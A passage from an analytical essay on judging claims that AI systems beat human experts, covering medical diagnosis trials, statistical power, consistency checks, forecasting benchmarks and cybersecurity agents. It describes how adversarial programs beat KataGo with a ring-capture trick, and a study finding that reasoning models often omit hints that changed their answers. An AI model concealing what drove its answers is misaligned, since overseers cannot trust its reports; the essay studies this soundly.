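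Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who watches the cost. Using OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, and 85.5% in its most accurate setting. Practising physicians with a median of 12 years' experience averaged 20%. Most of this gap came from o3, which scored 78.6% without the panel. At the 80% setting, the panel mainly helped by cutting the cost of tests from $7,850 to $2,397 a case.

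The 21 physicians were all generalists. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, they could not use search engines, textbooks or AI, or consult colleagues or specialists. *Microsoft Says Its AI Medical Tool is 4x Better Than Doctors* paraphrases Microsoft as saying that these limits were meant to allow a fair comparison with raw human performance. Microsoft acknowledged that doctors may have these aids in everyday practice.

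The argument for this rule is that letting doctors use a search engine would stop the test from measuring their own ability. But o3 learned a great deal of medical text in training and can in effect consult it during the test. Barring doctors from looking things up therefore tests their memory as much as their reasoning, particularly for rare diseases that a generalist might never see. In a hospital, a generalist would look such a case up or refer it to a specialist. The result is good evidence that the system beats unaided generalists at this task, but poor evidence that patients would get better diagnoses from it than from a hospital.

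Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, think that researchers should not stage this contest at all, and should build tools that make good doctors better. They also object that Microsoft's research had not been peer reviewed when the claims about it appeared. Their first point is about what developers should aim for, and it doesn't affect whether the system is more accurate. Accuracy still matters to a hospital deciding how much to rely on the system.

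The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists several other trials that found smaller gaps. In one, 20 internal medicine physicians worked on 302 cases from the same journal series. Their top ten suggestions included the right diagnosis 44.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a Google model. These scores are not directly comparable with Microsoft's, because Microsoft's test allowed only one answer and the Google model was older. Still, the doctors' score depended heavily on how they were tested. The table shows four further trials.

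| Task | Doctors in the comparison | Measure | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat with actors playing patients | 20 in primary care | Right diagnosis in top three | 76% | 90% |
| The same with skin images, heart traces and documents | 19 in primary care | Right diagnosis in top three | 68% | 80% |
| Treatment planning over several visits | 21 in primary care | Appropriate plan at first visit | 72% | 95% |
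| Simulated emergency department using past records | 10 from three specialties | Right diagnosis | 78.1% | 87.8% |

The AI led in all four trials, by 10 to 23 percentage points, which makes it harder to dismiss the medical results as the product of one unfair test. But the first three distorted the comparison by making doctors type to their patients, which few normally do, while a language model always works in text. All four also used simulated consultations, so they do not show what would happen to real patients.

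Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) reports on a Mass General Brigham study of 21 language models that were much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at the open-ended reasoning that comes first. This can be consistent with the emergency results, where o1 had its largest lead over doctors at triage, because a model can do worse at triage than at admission and still beat doctors there if they find triage even harder. Only a comparison with people doing the same task can show whether a model outperforms them.

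### How many people?

Even with suitable experts and equal conditions, a comparison may be too small to detect a real difference. Suppose that human teams stop 60% of intrusions and an automated defender stops 75%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, called 80% power, and a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. If every incident is independent, each side needs about this many:

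n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 149

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.15 is the difference to be detected. The emergency study had 76 patients, and with 76 incidents per side, researchers would detect a difference of 0.15 only about half the time.

Incidents handled by the same team are not independent, because a strong team tends to do well on all of them. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if knowing how a team did on one incident says nothing about how it will do on the next. If each team handles m incidents, the human side needs more incidents by a factor of

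1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten incidents per team and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the human side needs about 417 incidents from 42 teams instead of 149 incidents.

Giving each team more incidents does little to reduce the number of teams needed. With 50 incidents each, the study would still need 33 teams, and no number of incidents would bring that below 30. Extra incidents show more precisely how good these particular teams are, but not whether other teams are similar. For the same reason, 76 patients cannot make up for having only two physicians. Most existing comparisons fall far short of these numbers. One penetration-testing study, for example, had ten human professionals.

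Researchers can use somewhat fewer incidents if they give both sides the same ones, because neither side then gets an easier set by chance. Suppose the defender alone succeeds on 25% of incidents and the human team alone on 10%, while both succeed or both fail on the rest. About 120 shared incidents would be enough to detect this difference, if a different team handled each one. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 70% versus 75% success, would take about 1,250 incidents per side with separate sets, even if all the incidents were independent.

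## How can an answer be judged when no expert knows the right one?

Suppose researchers test a system on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and their answer key comes from experts who are right 90% of the time. A system that copied the experts, mistakes included, would score 100%, while a system that got every question right would score only 90%, because it would disagree with the key on the 100 questions where the key is wrong.

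Lower scores are hard to interpret too. A system that scores 90% disagrees with the key on 100 questions. The system is perfect if the experts got all of those wrong, but it is right only 80% of the time if they got all of them right. Any score above 90% means the system repeats some of the experts' mistakes.

Researchers can correct for a faulty key if they know how accurate it is, and if the system's mistakes are independent of the experts'. A system with accuracy a would then agree with this key with probability

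0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

so a score of 86% would imply an accuracy of 95%. But a system that learned from what experts have written probably shares some of their mistakes, and measuring the accuracy of the key requires a better source of truth than the experts who wrote it.

### Asking the experts again

Researchers can improve the answer key by giving experts more time, reference books or colleagues to consult. A majority vote also removes many independent mistakes, but not the ones experts share, such as when three doctors give the same wrong answer because they all learned the same outdated rule.

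Experts can also review the system's answers instead of writing their own. This is often easier, since a mathematician may be able to follow a proof they would never have found. But they may accept a wrong answer if the argument for it is fluent, especially if they are short of time.

To save money, researchers may have experts recheck only the questions where the system and the answer key disagree, which favours the system. Suppose the key and the system are each wrong on 100 of the 1,000 questions, including 20 where both give the same wrong answer. Rechecking the disagreements corrects 80 errors in the key, but the system's 20 matching errors still count as correct, so it scores 92% although it is right 90% of the time. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would reveal the problem.

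Good reviewers are also scarce. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that easy questions stop distinguishing between systems as the systems improve, so a test comes to depend on its hardest questions, which few people can write. They assume in their model, but do not show, that the cost of such questions rises at an increasing rate with difficulty. Paying for better experts will not solve the problem if a system surpasses the best ones.

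### Proofs and programs

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that lets people or AI systems write a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. Nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof or understand how the system found it. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many, but not all, of the mathematics manuscripts it released in October 2026.

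A person still has to check that the formal statement means what readers think it means. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that a − b is never negative for these numbers, although in ordinary arithmetic 3 − 5 is −2. The proof is valid, but most readers would take the statement to mean something else. Checking the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking a long proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject.

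Running a program on test inputs is a weaker check than a proof. A program for sorting lists of numbers could pass a thousand tests and still delete duplicates, if none of the test lists contained the same number twice. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program meets a written requirement for every input, but the requirement has to be complete. If it says only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

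One successful run can be enough to confirm a claim that something exists. If an attack program takes over a test machine, the machine had a flaw, even if no expert suspected it. A failed attack does not show that the machine is secure.

### Checking answers against each other

Most questions have no formal proof and no program to run. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a way to find mistakes in such cases without knowing any of the correct answers. Researchers choose questions whose correct answers must be related in a way that people can verify. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. In general:

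if P(x₁, x₂, …) then Q(y₁, y₂, …)

Here the x's are questions and the y's are their correct answers. P is a relation between the questions, and Q is the relation that must then hold between the correct answers. If P holds but the system's answers do not satisfy Q, at least one answer is wrong, though the check does not show which.

Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself when somebody rewords a question or asks the opposite one, but its forecasts are useless.

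Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They changed positions in ways that should leave the rating about the same, and counted how often the rating changed.

| Change | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.25 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
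| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but the move let White threaten checkmate, and Leela's estimate then fell to 0%. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced errors only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm to look for errors instead of sampling at random, they found up to nine times as many large ones.

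Leela still beats human players, so none of this shows that it is worse than they are. An engine can outperform every expert and still make some errors that a beginner could recognise.

The next test used 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 versions. The table shows how often two of OpenAI's language models strongly violated each rule.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
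| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities, such as world records, move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule may partly reflect the scoring. For the first two rules, a gap of more than 20 percentage points counted as a strong violation. For Bayes' rule, Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the gap before applying the same threshold of 0.2, so any gap above 4 points counted. Each side of that equation is the chance that both events happen, which is often small, so a 4-point gap may still be a serious error.

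Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. A more lasting concern is that a system can learn to pass one check without becoming more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its strong violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But its violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for rewording and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. These increases come from only a handful of questions and could be due to chance, but the results don't show that the improvement spread to the other checks.

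The legal tests used decisions that people dispute. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, then decided again after the researchers made each criminal record better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When the researchers reworded the fact it weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

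In later work, Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters on ten consistency rules, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known. The winner of one contest for forecasting programs improved its forecasts by considering related questions together, such as economic growth in summer, autumn and winter. Consistency may therefore be some evidence of accuracy, though it would be weaker evidence for a system trained to pass the checks.

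Similar tests could apply to an automated network defender. Renaming the machines in a log should not change the defender's decision, and stronger evidence of an attack on a machine should not make the defender less likely to act.

### Waiting for the outcome

Researchers can judge some answers by waiting for the outcome. A chess game ends with a result, although the result does not show which moves were mistakes. Researchers can also check forecasts of elections or prices once the outcome is known. They often use the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. One outcome cannot show whether 80% was the right probability, so researchers average the scores over many questions.

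Testing a system on past events is quicker than waiting for new ones but risky, because the outcomes may be in its training data or search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review from the forecasting platform Metaculus, finds this and other faults in early claims that language models had matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. In one study, a program beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, scoring 0.0934 against 0.0952 (lower is better), but only after a statistical adjustment that the researchers did not apply to the crowd. An informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

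ForecastBench avoids this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported in October 2025 that superforecasters were still ahead, scoring 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). By July 2026 the gap had almost closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

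The test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data do not rule out equal accuracy but do not establish it either. The superforecasters, who provide the human baseline, last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute has to extrapolate from those forecasts, and it acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

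Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable and resembles the one against testing doctors without their books.

Copying is a problem here too, because ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with those prices in a pseudonymous post, *The copier line*, and found none that demonstrably beat them. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Parity on these questions might therefore mean only that both are about as accurate as the market price.

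Metaculus has a more current human baseline, because its professional forecasters and the bots answer the same new questions in the same season. The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
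| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which compared ten professionals with a team of the top ten bots. The p-value was 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could actually be about six points better. The best bots have clearly improved a lot since 2025, but the typical bot has not caught up, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Professionals also took the top four places in the individual ranking.

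AI systems appear to have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had earlier described such tournament successes as "more like exhibition results". A rank in the Cup depends heavily on who takes part. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, and still ranked 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

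Together, these results suggest that the best systems are now about as good as strong human forecasters on questions of this kind, but do not yet show that they are better.

Some forecasts can never be scored. If someone predicts how a new tax would affect crime and the government never introduces the tax, there is no outcome to compare with the prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that prediction markets have to refund bets on such conditional questions when the condition isn't met. It also reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

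### Outcomes that a decision hides

Bail decisions create the same difficulty. The court sees whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that person, so nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*, in which researchers see an outcome only if an earlier decision allowed it to happen.

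The simplest remedy is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same file. But judges also see things that are not in the file. Suppose two defendants have identical files, and a judge releases the one whose family came to court and jails the one who threatened a witness. Researchers who look only at the released defendant will underestimate the risk of releasing people with that file.

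Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed another remedy, contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. A strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 77 of them fail to return. A lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000. Researchers take those 900, whose outcomes they know, and remove the 200 that a formula rates riskiest. If 49 of the remaining 700 failed to return, the formula did better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

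This test works only if the judges see similar defendants, which is why random assignment matters. It cannot evaluate a policy that releases more people than the lenient judge does. It also leaves the lenient judge's 100 jailed defendants in jail, so it tests the formula as an addition to that judge's decisions, not as a complete replacement.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail in New York City. They estimated that a formula could reduce crime, which here mostly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These figures come from a simulation that assumes jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with identical files. The formula also did better than judges in a contraction test, which does not need that assumption.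 Judges may also have had other aims, such as keeping a parent with their children, which a comparison based on court appearances leaves out.

When an automated network defender blocks a connection, the block itself doesn't show whether the connection was hostile. Suppose it blocks 100 connections. It may have stopped 100 attacks or turned away 100 customers, and its log could look the same in both cases. Complaints will reveal some of the mistakes, but many customers will leave without complaining. If the developers count every blocked connection as an attack when they score the defender, it will appear to have raised no false alarms.

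The company could divert a random sample of the blocked connections into a closed-off copy of its network and watch what they do. If it diverted 20 of the 100 and 5 turned out to be hostile, its best estimate would be that a quarter of the blocked connections were attacks. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 49%. The estimate would also be too low if some attackers recognised the copy and did nothing hostile there.

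The company can also use contraction if it assigns alerts at random to analysts who differ in how readily they block connections. But it may not notice that a connection it allowed was hostile, whereas a court knows whether a released defendant came back. Attacks are also rare, so even the most lenient analyst may let through too few for a useful comparison.

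## Does a better result show better reasoning?

Suppose a system beats suitable experts in a fair test, real outcomes confirm its answers, and its developer says that it reasons better than the experts. Whether the score supports this claim depends partly on what reasoning is, and there are two main views on that.

### Outcome and process

On the outcome view, reasoning well means succeeding reliably on varied and unfamiliar problems. People usually judge one another this way. A university finds out whether a student can reason by setting her problems she hasn't seen before, not by looking inside her brain. Supporters of this view can also answer the suspicion that machines only remember. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, so no program could store a good move for each one. If a program keeps finding good moves in positions that nobody has reached before, it must be working them out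 rather than remembering them.

On the process view, it matters how the system gets its answers, because very different processes can earn the same score. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up its replies in a table containing a sensible reply for every possible conversation of limited length. It would talk like an intelligent person, but few people would say it reasons. Nobody could build a table that large, but smaller versions of the problem are common. A child who has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 will get the same mark on a test of that table as a child who knows how to multiply, but only the second child can work out 23 × 47.

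Someone who holds the outcome view would not be impressed by the first child either, because a test of familiar questions isn't varied enough. The two views differ mainly over a system that succeeds almost everywhere by a method such as searching through millions of possibilities. Few systems do this, so in practice both sides usually need to know whether the system would perform as well outside the test.

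### Formulas that beat clinicians

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed roughly twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. The formulas nearly always did as well or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) later combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

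As with the relapse formula, few people would call these formulas better reasoners, which favours the process view. Defenders of the outcome view can reply that each formula makes only one kind of prediction. In Meehl's example of this limitation, a formula might give a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will ignore the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for injuries. Still, the clinicians in these studies could take such facts into account, and they usually did no better overall. Perhaps such cases are rare, or perhaps clinicians also make exceptions when they shouldn't.

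Some differences in results may not come from differences in reasoning. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors mainly to their different thresholds for a positive diagnosis. Suppose a doctor's estimate of each patient's probability of disease matches a formula's, but the doctor's threshold is 15% and the formula's is 5%. The formula will miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and neither the doctor nor the formula has reasoned better.

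### The hole in KataGo

The Go program KataGo is a harder case for the outcome view, because it beats the best human players at a game that seems to demand reasoning. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and searches ahead before choosing a move. Its developers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines per move.

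Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but could not see the numbers inside the network.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then blocked early passing and trained another attacker, which got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded and captured the ring. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond human strength. At ten million visits, where one move can take over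 an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

KataGo beats professionals and the attacker beats KataGo, but the attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, so no single ranking by strength fits these results.

People can use the trick too. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He even won after giving it nine free stones, an enormous advantage. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy, and other players have since used it to beat several top Go programs.

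KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions of this kind. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. After more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against a patched version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others.

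| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move | Results with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-made attack positions | 91% | 512 | This attack fades, but another won 56% against a newer version at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 81% | 512 | 4% at 4,096 visits, but another attacker won 42% at 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 | Not tested at a higher level here |

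The 91% and 81% win rates were measured with KataGo using 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues consider it superhuman from about 64 visits, but it can use far more than 512. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR AI, reports that with more search, one ring attack's win rate against a patched KataGo fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. The defences made attacks harder, but none removed the problem. The attack that won 91% didn't use a ring, but got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

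Changing the network type didn't help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training a program only against itself. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both types recognises ring patterns better, but Tseng and colleagues say it is still vulnerable. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) applied self-play training like KataGo's to Connect Four and Chomp, two games small enough for a computer to calculate the best play. The programs played strongly but still gave up winning positions. This fits the KataGo results, although two small games can't show how common the problem is.

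KataGo seems to lack some understanding that human players acquire easily. People can teach a novice to defend against the ring attack, while KataGo kept losing to new variants after training on many examples. A defender of the outcome view could still fairly object to treating KataGo as uniquely fragile, because people have blind spots too. Nobody has spent thousands of days of computing on finding the flaw in one particular Go champion who was unable to learn from defeats.

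KataGo's creator, David Wu, told Scientific American for *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. Adam Gleave, who worked on both attack papers, now calls them "typically superhuman".

### When an opponent chooses the cases

An average result predicts future performance only if future cases resemble the ones in the test. Suppose an automated network defender stops 99% of ordinary attacks but only 3% of those that use one unusual technique, while human analysts stop 90% of both kinds. If one attack in 10,000 uses the technique, the defender stops 98.99% overall, and a test would hardly reveal the weakness. But attackers who know about the weakness will use the technique every time, and the defender will stop only 3% of their attacks. The analysts are the better choice once more than about 9% of all attacks use the technique.

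S(t) is again the system's expected score on task t. An opponent who can choose any task reduces the result from the average of S(t) to its minimum. Real attackers get results somewhere in between, because they first have to find a weakness. Training the ring attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, which is a serious obstacle, but once the method was public, copying it took almost no effort.

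Direct contests can also fail to show such differences. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic were closely matched when they played each other, but their results differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them. This training was run only once for each program, so part of the gap could be luck.

### Separating reasoning from its substitutes

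Researchers can change one thing about the test at a time to check whether a high score comes from memory, a shortcut, tools or speed.

Researchers can check for shortcuts by altering a detail that should change the answer, or one that shouldn't, and seeing whether the answer changes. In Go, moving a single stone can break a ring. Wang and colleagues compared the activity inside KataGo's network for two positions that differed by one stone, one with a ring and one without. The main differences were in a few channels of a late layer, and training against the attack changed the same channels. This is direct evidence about the process, which researchers rarely have for a human expert.

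A system's training data may have included the test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. Researchers can check for this by writing new questions, but a lower score on them isn't enough to show contamination, since they might be harder. Suppose a system scores 90% on the published questions and 70% on the new ones, while experts who have seen neither set score 75% and 74%. Difficulty explains perhaps one point of the system's 20-point fall, and the other 19 probably come from its familiarity with the published questions.

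*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) found signs of contamination in a well-known programming benchmark. Language models read the description of a software bug, without seeing the code, and had to name the file that needed fixing. They were right up to 76% of the time on the benchmark's bugs, but at most 53% of the time on bugs from projects outside it. Memory is a likely explanation for the gap, though the models may be remembering famous projects more than the test itself. Memory doesn't account for all of the 76%, because the models could often identify the file from the description even for projects outside the benchmark.

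Removing a system's tools shows how much of its result depends on them. Without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player, so its network is already good at judging positions, and search makes it superhuman. The test doesn't settle whether that search counts as reasoning, and the two views differ on that.

The effect of speed is easiest to test in a simulator. Suppose the night-shift defender contains 80% of simulated intrusions and the analysts contain 60%. If the analysts also reach 80% when the simulator is paused to give them time to think, the defender's advantage was speed. The company may still want to buy the defender, because analysts can't pause a real intrusion.

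### Reading the model's own account

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not describe what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

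Both models are old, and those rates may not hold for newer ones. A model can also answer many multiple-choice questions without writing out any steps, so it relies less on written steps there than in a long calculation. Researchers can test whether a model relied on a written step by deleting or changing it. If the final answer stays the same, the step probably wasn't needed.

People also give inaccurate explanations of their own choices, so a system may have reasoned even if its explanation is unfaithful. A valid argument is useful even if the model reached its conclusion some other way. But a developer who offers the written steps as evidence of how a system reasons has to show that the answer depended on them.

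### The G-CTR experiments

G-CTR, the game-theoretic guidance behind the "cybersecurity superintelligence" claim, is a good test case. Its developers accept much of the process view. In the superintelligence paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that a system matching experts at 3,600 times their speed would still only have human-equivalent reasoning. Their claim that G-CTR reasons better than humans is based on experiments from an earlier paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*.

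A language model reads the log of the agent attempting the break-in and maps the possible attack routes as a graph of steps. Software scores each link by the number of messages, the amount of text and the money spent between a step and the next weakness. An algorithm then treats the graph as a game in which an attacker picks a route and a defender picks places to inspect. It looks for an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. At the equilibrium in one example, the defender puts 67% of its effort into one point and 33% into another, which limits the attacker's chance of success to 3.5%. G-CTR then adds a summary, called a digest, to the agent's instructions.

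The 44 runs on the cyber range had three versions of this arrangement.

| Guidance | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| Game theory, with a digest written by fixed rules | 15 | 3 | 20.0% |
| Game theory, with a digest written by a language model | 14 | 6 | 42.9% |

According to the abstract, adding the digest raised success from 20.0% to 42.9%. But both figures are for agents that had the game theory, so 20.0% is not the rate without guidance. The two groups differed in who wrote the digest. Adding the game theory with a rule-based digest produced one more success in 15 runs.

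The proper comparison with no guidance is more favourable, at 13.3% against 42.9%. But the samples are small, and chance could explain either difference. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives p-values of about 0.11 for this comparison and 0.25 for the one in the abstract.

The experiment also lacks a fourth version, in which a language model summarises the log without any game theory. A long log is hard to follow, so a clear summary might help by itself. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the strategic calculation contributed anything to the 42.9%.

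All 44 runs used one model on one challenge, which was based on Shellshock, a famous software flaw that became public in 2014. Every version had the same chance to benefit from what the model had read about the flaw, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. But the test was neither varied nor unfamiliar, so it would be weak evidence of reasoning even on the outcome view.

The 2-to-1 result comes from contests in which each team attacked and defended. In the best version, a team's attacking and defending agents shared one graph. That team won 52.4% of games to the unguided team's 28.6% on one challenge, with the rest tied, but only 38.1% to 33.3% on the second. Both challenges were labelled "very easy". The paper gives 25 matches per pairing, but these percentages fit 21 matches, which would mean 11 wins to 6 and 8 wins to 7. The combined score would then be 19 to 13, and two equally good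 teams would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

The agents in the best version also shared their context, so some of the improvement may come from better communication. Teams with guidance only for the attacker lost more often than they won on both challenges. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that the guided attackers fixated on routes that no longer worked. If so, the guidance sometimes made them worse at adapting to an opponent, which is a large part of strategic reasoning.

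The argument seems to be that CAI, the unguided system, performs at expert level and the guided system beats CAI, so the guided system must also beat experts. This kind of inference can fail. In Go, the ring attacker loses to amateurs even though it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. The claim that CAI performs at expert level is also weak. The superintelligence paper says that CAI had not matched human strategic reasoning, so a system could improve on CAI considerably and still be behind humans.

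In the original paper, human experts made the reference graphs for five exercises. The language models found 70% to 90% of the experts' main points and worked at least 60 times faster. Because the experts' graphs were the standard, the models could at best equal them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call human expertise "unmatched" at capturing subtle and indirect attack behaviour, and they leave exercises against the best human red teams for future work.

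## When does a system's output count as new knowledge?

A system can find something new without outperforming experts or reasoning better than they do, as McCune's program did when it settled the Robbins problem. A claim that a system has produced new knowledge is about one output, and the evidence for it can come from outside the system.

If new knowledge only has to be true, justified and previously unknown, it is easy to produce. Multiplying two random 40-digit numbers on a computer gives a true answer that you have good reason to believe and that almost certainly nobody has known before. Hardly anyone would call it a discovery, so researchers who build discovery programs usually set a stricter standard.

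### Working definitions

The table compares three definitions. The first, from 1996, is the usual one in data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data. The second comes from Valdés-Pérez's *Principles of Human Computer Collaboration for Knowledge Discovery in Science* (1999). The third is the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of a creative idea.

| Condition | Data mining | Valdés-Pérez | Boden |
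|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Valid | Plausible | None |
| Newness | Novel | Novel | New to its maker, or new in history |
| Worth | Potentially useful | Interesting | Surprising and valuable |
| Clarity | Ultimately understandable | Intelligible | None |

In data mining, a pattern is valid if it also holds, with some degree of certainty, in data the program has not seen. Plausibility is a weaker standard than validity, because a hypothesis can be plausible before anyone has tested it and later turn out to be false. A knowledge claim therefore needs more support than the plausibility that Valdés-Pérez's definition requires.

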